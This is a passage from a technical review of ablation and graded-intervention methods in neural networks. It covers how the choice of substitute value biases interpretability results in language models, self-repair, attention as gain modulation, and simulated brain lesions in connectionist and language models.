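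Both teams define a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least a thousand times the median. Zero is therefore very far from its usual value in all 17 models, yet setting it to zero had almost no effect in several of them. As in the rectifier example with the hidden pathway, whether an extreme substitute inflates the effect depends on the rest of the network. Owen and colleagues tried to predict which models the substitution would damage and found only a weak pattern. Damage tended to be worse where the massive activations rise quickly in the first few layers, stay nearly constant and fall quickly at the end, but Gemma-7B was an exception.

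Whether zero is an extreme value for an activation can also depend on the input. In Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, massive activations appear only if the text starts with the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence. Two experiments on the same model can therefore differ in this respect if only one of them includes the token.

### Optimal ablation

Zero and the mean are both guesses about which value will do least harm beyond removing the unit's information. Optimal ablation replaces the guess with a search. The substitute is the constant

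$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\big[\,L\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)\,\big]$$

where $X$ is a prompt drawn from the task $D$, $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M(X; a)$ is its output when the unit is fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs, for example by KL divergence. No formula gives $a^{*}$ directly. Li and Janson start from the unit's mean and use gradient descent, which changes the constant in small steps that each reduce the average difference. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

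No other total ablation can have a smaller effect on the same task. This is true by definition for any other constant, including zero and the mean. It also holds for resample ablation, because the expected effect of a random draw is an average of the effects of the possible constants, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

This lets Li and Janson separate deletion from spoofing. In a total ablation, the deletion is the same whichever substitute the researcher uses, so if zero does more damage than $a^{*}$, the zero itself must cause the excess. The optimal effect is an upper limit on the harm from deletion, because perhaps no constant is entirely neutral and the effect may still include some spoofing.

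They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that of mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that of resample ablation. On their account, about 89 per cent of a typical zero-ablation effect in this experiment came from the substituted value rather than the lost information.

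The substitute also changed the ranking of the components. Li and Janson took their reference ranking from counterfactual ablation, which uses activations from a prompt that is identical except for the names. The optimal ablation ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with this reference, the mean and resample rankings about 0.83, and the zero ranking 0.590. Zero ablation can therefore lead a researcher to different attention heads, and rescaling every effect by a constant wouldn't correct this.

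Li and Janson also repeated a test of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. The test corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the normal activations of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Earlier researchers had corrupted the subject with random noise, but Li and Janson used an optimal constant. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. In groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. They regard the more localised result as more accurate. That is plausible, but nobody has independently established where the model stores these facts, so it could still be wrong.

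Optimal ablation makes an intervention as harmless as a constant can be, but it does not make it natural, because $a^{*}$ need not be a value that the unit ever takes. The search also gains freedom when a researcher ablates many components together. Li and Janson did so to test circuits, which are small sets of connected components that may be enough to perform a task. They ablated every connection outside a circuit of 1,000 connections and fitted the constants at the same time. The remaining damage was 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with resampling. The constants carry no information about which names are in the current prompt, but together they might hold later layers in a state that suits the task. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the fitting rather than from what the circuit does.

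Optimal ablation measures only one kind of importance. In LLaMA2-7B, replacing the massive activations with their mean changes almost nothing, so their effect under optimal ablation must be close to zero. The whole collapse under zero ablation would then count as spoofing. This fits the formal definition, because the zeros put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Still, "false information" is a poor description of removing a constant that the model relies on. The collapse is irrelevant to what the activations convey about a particular text, but it matters to an engineer who plans to compress the model by deleting them.

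### Recent robustness checks

Many researchers now repeat their main experiment with a second substitute. This is more reassuring when the two substitutes are very different.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models, with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. They used half the pairs to find the 1 per cent of units whose activation magnitudes best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and measured, on the other half, how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They repeated the ablation with a mean value in place of zero and compared the loss of accuracy for each phenomenon. The losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999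 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the activation of every ablated unit with the same number, the average over all units in all layers, rather than with that unit's own mean. In the five models with high correlations, this number was on the order of 0.0001 or smaller, so mean ablation was practically the same as zero ablation and the results could hardly have differed. GPT-2 XL was a better test because its average was often far from zero. In that model, the choice of substitute changed which phenomena seemed to depend most on the selected units.

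The averages over all seven models show another difference:

| Substitute | Loss from the selected units | Loss from random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 points |
| Single overall mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 2.06 points |

The loss from ablating the selected units hardly changed, but ablating random units became more than three times as damaging, so the extra damage from choosing the right units shrank by about two thirds. Most of this change presumably comes from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, since the two substitutes are nearly the same in five models. The selected units still mattered more than random ones on average, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the size of their advantage depends on the substitute.

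Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a better check. They identified circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion weights. They built each circuit either from whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) or from individual neurons. Their main experiments used zero ablation, although they call zero an arbitrary value for the model. For the check, they set each unit to its own mean at each position in the prompt, calculated over altered versions of the task's prompts.

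Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for components, and of 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on how the circuit was selected. The losses were also similar in size, which the correlation alone would not show, since one substitute could consistently do twice the damage of the other. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating a circuit instead of a random set of similar units, as a share of normal accuracy. For one kind of component circuit, it was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. The difference between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits was only 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with means. Both figures support the study's conclusion that these component circuits are not specific to their tasks.

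Zero and mean ablation give similar results here, although Li and Janson found large differences between substitutes. The two studies used different models and output measures, and many changes that affect KL divergence leave accuracy unchanged. The number of ablated units probably matters too, since Li and Janson ablated one component at a time, while Li and Subramani removed whole circuits. If removing a circuit ruins the model's performance with either substitute, the two accuracy losses must be similar, even if the internal damage differs.

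*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tests larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons and replaced their activations with values from an alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. The researchers had selected the neurons by estimating the effect of this same replacement, so the neurons might have mattered only under that intervention. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, which makes this unlikely.

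### When zero is close to neutral

Zero has no fixed meaning across units. A researcher can get a first idea of how unusual it is from the unit's mean and standard deviation on ordinary inputs. Measurements by Sun and colleagues give the following distances:

| Activation | Mean ± standard deviation | Distance of zero from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in LLaMA2-7B | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 18 |
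| Largest in LLaMA2-13B | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 88 |
| Median-sized in LLaMA2-7B | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 |

For the median-sized activation, zero is an ordinary value. The same is true of any unit whose activations spread evenly around zero, and for such a unit zero and mean ablation are almost the same thing. A rectifier unit that is silent on most inputs is another favourable case, even if its mean is well above zero. Its standard deviation can mislead, so it is better to count how often the unit actually outputs zero. Zero is extreme for a unit with a large constant level and little variation, and then the ablation mostly tests whether the network needs the constant. (The distance can also be treated as a dose and varied, instead of being fixed by the choice of zero.)

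These checks cover one unit at a time, but most of the experiments above ablated many units together. Suppose 100 units are each silent on 90 per cent of inputs, independently of one another. Zero is then each unit's most common value, but all 100 are silent together on only $0.9^{100}$ of inputs, or about one in 38,000. Units in real networks are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. It is likely to be especially low when researchers ablate the units that respond most strongly to a task and then test the network on that same task, because the units are least likely to be silent on those inputs.

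## Experiments that turn units down by degrees

Brains adjust activity by degrees. Researchers can imitate this by multiplying an artificial unit's activation by a number near 1, or by moving it only part of the way towards a substitute value. These experiments show how a network behaves between normal operation and ablation, and let researchers measure how extreme an ordinary ablation is.

### Attention as a change of gain

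Attention modestly changes how much sensory neurons fire. One experiment recorded neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion. They fired about 7 per cent more when the animal attended to the direction they preferred, and less by a similar amount when it attended to a direction they did not prefer. In the feature similarity gain model, attention multiplies each neuron's response by a factor that depends on how well the neuron's preferences match the attended feature. Chemical modulators such as noradrenaline usually act less selectively, on broad populations of neurons.

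Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, applied the attention rule to VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They replaced its final layer, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, with 20 detectors that each decide whether one kind of object is present. They made the task hard by overlaying two photographs or arranging four in a grid. The detectors were right on 64.4 per cent of the overlaid images and 55.6 per cent of the grids, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

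To simulate attention to one kind of object, Lindsay and Miller scaled the response of every unit in a channel by

$$g = 1 + \beta f$$

where $f$ is the channel's tuning value, which is positive if the channel responds to that object more than it does on average and negative if it responds less. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of attention. The average magnitude of $f$ was 0.38, so with $\beta = 0.75$ a typical channel that prefers the object has a gain of 1.285, and a channel with the opposite tuning has a gain of 0.715.

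At the last convolutional layer, this scaling raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 points on the grids. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller chose the most effective strength for each category. In control experiments, scaling that ignored the tuning did not produce the improvement, and reversing the sign of the tuning values made performance worse. The improvement therefore depends on which channels are turned up and which are turned down, so ablating the channels one at a time would be unlikely to reveal it.

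As the attention strength $\beta$ increased, the detectors at first found more of the objects that were present, but then produced more and more false alarms, until overall performance fell.

A channel's tuning was also a poor guide to the effect of adjusting it. Lindsay and Miller compared each channel's tuning values with its gradients for the same categories and found that the correlation rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones. Some channels that responded strongly to a category had negative gradients for it, so turning them up made the network less likely to choose that category. Lindsay and Miller point out that an ablation study also found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its effect on classification, so graded changes and complete removal support the same conclusion here.

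*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* criticises the use of newly trained yes-or-no detectors. It argues that attention in the brain temporarily reconfigures a general-purpose system, and that separate detectors constrain changes to the features less than the original 1,000-way output does. If so, the improvement from attention might be larger or smaller in a network that keeps its original output.

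### A dose scale for ablations

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place graded changes and ordinary ablations on the same scale. They asked four instruction-tuned language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the average logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, immediately after the word "Answer:". They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

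Suppose a unit's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the unit has its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two, which favours neither statement. This dose scales the substitution to the difference between two particular prompts, not to the unit's variation over all text.

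For example, take a unit whose activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5. The contrast is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one, which gives these doses:

| Substitute value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −5 | +5 |

The unit is normally 1 above its midpoint of 5 for "true" and 1 below it for "false". Zero ablation puts the unit 5 below the midpoint, which is a "false" signal five times as strong as normal. This reverses the signal on the true statement and amplifies it on the false one. Setting the unit to 5 instead removes the signal from both.

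This can make the measured effect depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose the unit simply adds $a - 5$ to the model's preference for "true" over "false", so it contributes 1 to the correct answer on both statements. Setting it to 5 lowers the contribution to 0 on both, an effect of −1. Setting it to 0 changes the contribution from 1 to −5 on the true statement, an effect of −6, and from 1 to 5 on the false statement, an effect of +4. A researcher who tested only true statements would find zero ablation six times as damaging as the neutral substitute, while one who tested only false statements would conclude that the unit had been harming performance. The average effect of zero ablation over both statements is −1, the same as for the neutral substitute, but only because this example is linear.

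Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but it may not be neutral for a given pair. If the unit's mean is 5 and its activations on a pair are 6.2 and 6.0, the dose on the first statement is −11. In the four models, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements is close to choosing with equal probability between a dose of +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which swaps the signal completely.

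A large dose can still produce a natural activation. The dose of −11 moves the unit only from 6.2 to 5, which may be an ordinary value on other statements. The dose is large because the two activations in the pair are so similar. The scale therefore measures how far a substitution distorts the information that distinguishes one statement from its partner. Researchers have to check separately whether the unit ever takes the substitute value.

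### Responses between normal operation and full inversion

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that they call the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the model's preference for the correct answers by 53 to 57 per cent. Before testing any dose, they chose to study other directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". The core could influence 81 of these directions.

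To measure a direction's contribution, they first set the core to a dose $\lambda$. They then replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had moved by the mirror-image amount, and recorded how much of the preference for the correct answer disappeared. A positive result means that the direction supports the correct answer at that dose, and a negative one that it opposes it. They described the results with a straight line:

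$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core. From −1 to +1, the slope $\gamma$ reliably differed from zero in 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative in 52 of those 68. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights because they become more favourable to the correct answer as the core's signal weakens. The other 16, which they call relays, weaken along with the core.

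The figure of 68 counts the directions with a detectable slope and does not test whether their responses are straight. As a better test of straightness, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines predicted between 65 per cent (Mistral) and 91 per cent (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. But the new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve might have done well, and quadratic curves through the same three points had less than a sixth of the squared error. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test does not single out a straight line. The responses are smooth and nearly straight in this range, with a small but measurable curvature.

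The line soon stops fitting outside the range. The table shows one counterweight neuron in Mistral on true statements. The fitted values come from the line's published intercept and slope, and the contributions are differences in logits.

| Dose on the core | Fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (full inversion) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
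| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

The neuron normally opposes the correct answer, and this opposition nearly disappears at full inversion. At more extreme doses the neuron supports the correct answer, but the support levels off after −5. Comparing only the first and last measurements gives a slope of about −0.28 per unit of dose, whereas the slope in the natural range is −0.40. Because an extreme intervention can make the normal dependence look too weak, as it does here, or too strong, as in the rectifier example with a hidden pathway, no general correction factor can convert the effect of an extreme dose into that of an ordinary one.

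The main experiments cover one task at one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also selected directions recognisably connected to truth and falsity, so the proportion with a detectable slope may differ elsewhere in the models. They leave open whether the same pattern appears when a model writes longer text.

### Compensation or a released opposition

Some ablations have surprisingly small effects because other components compensate for them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's original top answer.

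When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so earlier training with silenced units cannot explain the result. The researchers were puzzled that a model should be robust to damage that never occurs in use, and they conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components.

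Their paper includes two toy models that make the disagreement over self-repair precise. Suppose an early component sends $x$ to the output, where $x$ normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$:

$$\text{opposition: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{backup: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero raises $f$ by $u$ in both models, from $-u$ to 0 in the first and from 0 to $u$ in the second. One ablation cannot distinguish them, but halving $x$ can, because it raises $f$ by $u/2$ in the first model and by $u$ in the second.

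Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair is opposition of the first kind. The later component always opposes the earlier one, and an ablation removes the target of this opposition without activating anything new. This would explain the model's robustness without a special mechanism for handling damage. The smooth responses at intermediate doses support the argument. So does the alignment between the core's output weights and each direction's input weights, which can be measured without running the model. It predicted which directions would have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

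They also tested a rival explanation, that removing a large component enlarges the others through normalisation, as happens when massive activations are zeroed. This rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change for the three neurons they examined. However, they had replaced the core's activations with other values instead of deleting them, and they warn that rescaling could matter more in ordinary ablations.

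The idea of dormant backups still has defenders, including Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026). Their *Conditional Co-Ablation* studied GPT-2 small on the name-completion task that Li and Janson used. Ablating the three attention heads that mainly supply the name lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Ablating those three together with eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 heads' separate effects.

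Their method measures each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the set $S$ of main heads. The score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when a researcher ablates $u$. A high score means that the head matters more once the main heads are gone. A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that disturbed the model about as much as removing the main heads did. Removing these sets instead brought the figure down to 40 per cent, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not merely to the amount of damage.

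Gong and colleagues show that the backup heads matter after the main heads are gone, but not that they switch on. Suppose a head's contribution follows the line $E(\lambda) = 0.5 - 0.5\lambda$. It contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.5 when the main heads are neutral, the same as a dormant head that switches on, so measuring only before and after the ablation can't distinguish the two. They differ at a dose of +½, where the linear head contributes 0.25 and a head that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone still contributes nothing.

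Ahmad and colleagues also ran intermediate doses on this task, displacing two of the main heads. Of the seven later heads they list as backups, five had reliable negative slopes and nearly straight responses, and the other two responded too weakly to measure. This favours gradual release, but the five slopes were small, between −0.018 and −0.127. The steepest slope by far, −0.886, belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Their evidence supports standing opposition as a mechanism of self-repair, and probably a common one, but does not show that it is the only one.

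The dispute affects how to read a small ablation effect. Suppose a component directly adds 10 to an answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 3 because other components restore 7. If they restore 70 per cent of any loss, weakening the component by a tenth lowers the logit by 0.3, and the ablation effect of 3 is a good guide to how much the answer normally depends on the component. If they respond only to a severe loss, the same weakening lowers the logit by 1, and the ablation understates the normal dependence by a factor of more than three.

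### What a dose-response curve adds

Measuring the output at several points between normal operation and ablation shows where it changes. In the rectifier example, the output was $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-a)$ and ordinary inputs gave activations of 4, 5 and 6. Lowering $a$ from 6 to 0 in steps of 1 gives outputs of 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −3 and −6. The output falls by 1 per step until $a = 3$, stays at 0 between $a = 3$ and $a = 2$, and then falls by 3 per step. Even without knowing the network's equation, a researcher could use this curve to report a slope of 1 in the natural range and see that a different process determines the output below $a = 2$.

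A curve can also reveal a threshold, or an optimum like the one in Lindsay and Miller's experiment, but it describes only the units the researcher varied. In the three models with two core neurons, displacing both neurons moved the downstream directions more than displacing either one alone, and at low doses more than the two separate effects combined. Separate curves for the two neurons would not have predicted this.

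### Why a graded change may still be unrealistic

A gradual change can still be much larger than anything in a brain. Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, asked seven people to look for an object in a grid of four pictures, sometimes with a cue to the only picture that could contain it. The cue improved their sensitivity by a factor of 1.67. To reproduce the benefit in a four-layer network modelled on the visual system, Fox and colleagues multiplied the input from the cued picture by a gain that was highest at its centre. The maximum gain had to be about 4, far above the changes measured in neurons.

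The experiment still helped to identify gain as a cause of the improvement. Attention also shifts and shrinks receptive fields, the regions of an image to which neurons respond. The gain produced the same changes in the network, but those changes without the gain did not improve performance. Fox and colleagues think that the network needed so much gain because it lacks the brain's mechanisms for amplifying differences between responses. When they raised activations to the power of 3.8 and then normalised them, a gain of 1.1 became an effective gain of 1.37 after one layer. They did not include this step in their main model, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

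Lindsay and Miller's network came closer to realistic amounts. A change of about 5 per cent in its activity corresponded to the difference in performance between neutral and attended conditions in five experiments on people. Matching a macaque experiment, however, took a change of roughly 12 per cent, while recordings from the visual area V4 showed only 3.6 per cent. Lindsay and Miller suggest that changes in other areas, or in how neurons vary together, may explain the gap.

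Even a gain change of realistic size can push a unit outside its range for a particular task. In the true-or-false example, reducing the unit's gain by 7 per cent changes its activation from 6 to 5.58 on the true statement and from 4 to 3.72 on the false one. The doses are +0.58 and +1.28, so the signal weakens on the true statement and becomes abnormally strong on the false one. A reduction of 20 per cent gives doses of −0.2 and +1.8, which slightly inverts the signal on the true statement. This happens because scaling changes an activation in proportion to its distance from zero, while the information in this unit lies in small differences around 5. A dose of 0 removes the signal, but setting it requires the unit's activation on a partner statement that the model has not seen during that forward pass, and such a value is not available to any modulator in a brain.

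Biological realism also depends on where the change comes from. Lindsay and Miller imposed their gains from outside. In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, the gating mechanism is part of the network, and the units show changes similar to those that attention causes in the brain. This is closer to how a brain modulates itself, although different mechanisms can produce similar changes. Lindsay (2023) argues in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* that experiments on networks can show whether a change in activity is enough to alter behaviour, but give only indirect support for its role in the brain. Establishing that role requires manipulating real neural circuits.

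## Artificial lesions compared with disease and hardware faults

Brain damage is a natural process that silences neurons, so it might justify ablation where gain modulation can't. But injuries and diseases harm the brain in several ways, few of which resemble setting a chosen group of activations to zero. Researchers who use networks to imitate patients have therefore tried other kinds of damage. Their results show when the type of damage matters, and that similar errors in a network and a patient prove little.

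### From diseased tissue to damaged networks

A stroke kills a patch of brain tissue by cutting off its blood supply. Degenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's progress over years and leave healthy, failing and dead cells side by side. A violent blow to the head can stretch or tear axons, the long fibres that carry signals between distant cells, while the cells themselves survive.

Each kind of damage has a rough counterpart in a network. Ablating a group of units resembles the core of a stroke. Units in most networks have no position in space, however, so researchers usually confine the damage to one layer rather than to one patch. Removing more and more units at random resembles degeneration. Cutting connections while sparing the units resembles axonal injury. An injured axon may also carry signals more slowly, but a network that simply computes one layer after another has no delays to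 lengthen.

The practice of damaging a network to imitate patients goes back to a model of reading that Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice first described in 1989. They removed a small proportion of its connections or units, or added random noise to its activations. The damaged model made errors like those of some people whose reading is impaired by brain injury. David Plaut and Shallice later compared severed connections, removed units and noisy weights in models of the same disorder, and found that all three produced equivalent deficits. They attributed this to attractors, the stable patterns towards which a network's activity settles. Each kind of damage could distort the attractors, so that a written word led the network to the pattern for a related word.

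After such results, many modellers chose one kind of damage and assumed that the choice didn't matter. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested that assumption. They began with a survey that distinguishes five kinds of damage:

| Damage | What the researcher changes | A disorder modelled this way |
|---|---|---|
| Severed connections | Each weight becomes 0 with probability q | Semantic dementia |
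| Weight noise | Each weight w becomes w + ε, where ε is a random number | Herpes encephalitis |
| Unit ablation | All of a unit's outgoing weights become 0 with probability q | Naming problems in Alzheimer's disease |
| Activation noise | Each activation a becomes a + ε, with a new ε at every step | Disorganised action after brain injury |
| Weight scaling | Every weight w becomes sw, with s between 0 and 1 | Disturbed chemical modulation |

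Modellers usually leave the biases intact, so their unit ablation is milder than that in the robot experiment, where Lillian and colleagues also set biases to zero. Four of the five methods involve chance, so a researcher has to damage the same network many times and average the results. Weight scaling is the exception, because a given s always produces the same damaged network.

Weight noise stays the same from one trial to the next, so the network tends to repeat its response to a given picture. Activation noise changes on each trial, so the response can change too. Guest and colleagues mention patients with a semantic disorder who tend to give the same response, right or wrong, whenever they see the same item. Weight noise is the better model of these patients because it tends to produce the consistency observed in their responses.

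### A semantic model in which the damage type mattered

Herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often leaves people worse at naming living things than manufactured objects. Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that destroys knowledge of objects, usually affects both categories. Both conditions damage the front of the temporal lobes. Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that the two groups differ because of the type of damage, not its location. In their network, severing connections impaired the naming of both categories, whereas adding noise to the weights mainly impaired the naming of animals.

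The network has a central hub that links units for an object's name, appearance and verbal description. Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies of it on each of two sets of 48 objects. One set came with a public version of the model, and they generated the other from a template in the original description. Both differ from the set that Lambon Ralph and colleagues used, but in all three sets animals resemble one another more than artefacts do. To test naming, Guest and colleagues presented an object's visual features, let activity circulate through the hub, and took the most active name unit as the answer if its activation exceeded 0.5.

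They plotted accuracy against the amount of damage and measured the area between the curves for artefacts and animals. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean that the damaged network named artefacts better, and negative numbers mean that it named animals better.

| Damage | Public training set | Training set from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Severed connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
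| Weight noise | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Unit ablation | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Weight scaling | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With the public set, the network reproduced the contrast between the two diseases. With the other set, severing connections harmed the naming of artefacts more, a pattern seen in some patients with tumours at the back of the left temporal lobe but not in patients with semantic dementia. Weight noise was the only damage that had the same kind of effect with both sets. When Guest and colleagues generated more sets from the template, bringing the total to 20, the effects of severed connections and weight noise generally kept their directions. The average effects of unit ablation and weight scaling were too small relative to the variation between sets to have a clear direction.

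The number of features per object explains much of the reversal. Animals had about 42 features in the public set and 36 in the other, while artefacts had about 25 in both. Extra features make an object more robust when connections are cut, but animals are easier to confuse because they resemble one another. In the public set, these two effects happen to cancel out when connections are cut. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in a template-based set about as many features as in the public set, the network behaved as it had with the public set.

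They also questioned the explanation that severing connections "dims" the network's representations. Between 43 and 54 per cent of the weights in each part of the network were positive, so setting random weights to zero removes inhibition about as often as excitation. More generally, silencing part of a network by zero ablation can make the rest more active.

### An action model in which most types were equivalent

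The second model that Guest and colleagues examined simulates making tea and coffee. At each step, the network receives a description of the objects it is looking at and holding, and produces an action such as "pick up" or "fixate spoon". Context units feed the previous step's internal activity back into the network, which lets it track its place in the task. Botvinick and Plaut designed the model. When they added noise to the context units, it made errors like those of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who leave out, repeat or insert actions in everyday tasks.

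Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies of the network and ran each damaged copy 500 times on making coffee and 500 times on making tea. They compared five kinds of damage: adding noise to the context units, adding noise to the weights, severing 5 per cent of the recurrent connections, removing 5 per cent of the context units, and scaling the weights. All but weight scaling produced the same pattern, with errors clustered at the boundaries between subtasks, such as after adding sugar and before adding cream. Mild damage mostly caused errors in whole subtasks, while severe damage caused errors within them. The network tended to leave out a subtask when making coffee and to insert one from coffee-making, such as adding cream, when making tea.

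Weight scaling, which weakens the weights uniformly, caused no errors on coffee until the scaling factor s fell below 0.88, or on tea until it fell below 0.49. Below those thresholds the network only left out subtasks, whereas the other four kinds of damage caused a mixture of errors that changed gradually.

The equivalence is qualitative. Guest and colleagues had no common scale for comparing damage to 5 per cent of connections with a given amount of noise, so the result shows that different kinds of damage lead to the same sorts of error, not that they do equal harm. Extending the pattern to other tasks would also be risky. The network leaves out the cream because tea is the only other drink it was trained to make, and Guest and colleagues expect that training on more tasks would make insertions more common than omissions.

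Neither model supports a general rule for translating disease into artificial damage. Some modellers have assumed that severed connections represent injury to white matter, which consists mostly of axons, and that weight noise represents injury to grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies. Guest and colleagues found no support for this assumption. For the biological plausibility objection, this means that replacing zero ablation with more lifelike damage may or may not change the result, and finding out requires an experiment that varies both the damage and the training data.

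### Language models with simulated aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Since 2025, several teams have damaged large language models and compared the models' errors with those of people with aphasia. Unlike the older networks, these models were not built or trained to imitate patients.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, from January 2026, tried to imitate two classical types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in simplified grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often without clear meaning. The study used OLMo, which has ordinary feed-forward blocks, and a related model, OLMoE, which divides each block into 64 "experts" and sends each token to eight of them.

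To choose what to damage, they briefly trained each model on transcripts from one group of patients and scored every unit by

$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{\theta \in u}\sum_{s} \left| g_\theta^{(s)}\, \theta^{(s)} \right|$$

where $\theta$ is a weight in unit $u$ and $g_\theta^{(s)}$ is its gradient at training step $s$. A unit scores highly if it has large weights that the patients' language pushes strongly to change. They then returned to the original model and damaged up to 2 per cent of its units, starting with the highest scores.

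One study describes two ways to lesion an artificial neural network. The first sets a unit's output to zero. The second replaces the unit's weights with random values like those of an untrained network, so the unit stays active but loses what it has learned. The study argues that using both methods reflects clinical reality better, because injured tissue can remain active but work badly. However, its published curves come only from randomizing weights, so it doesn't show whether the two methods have different effects.

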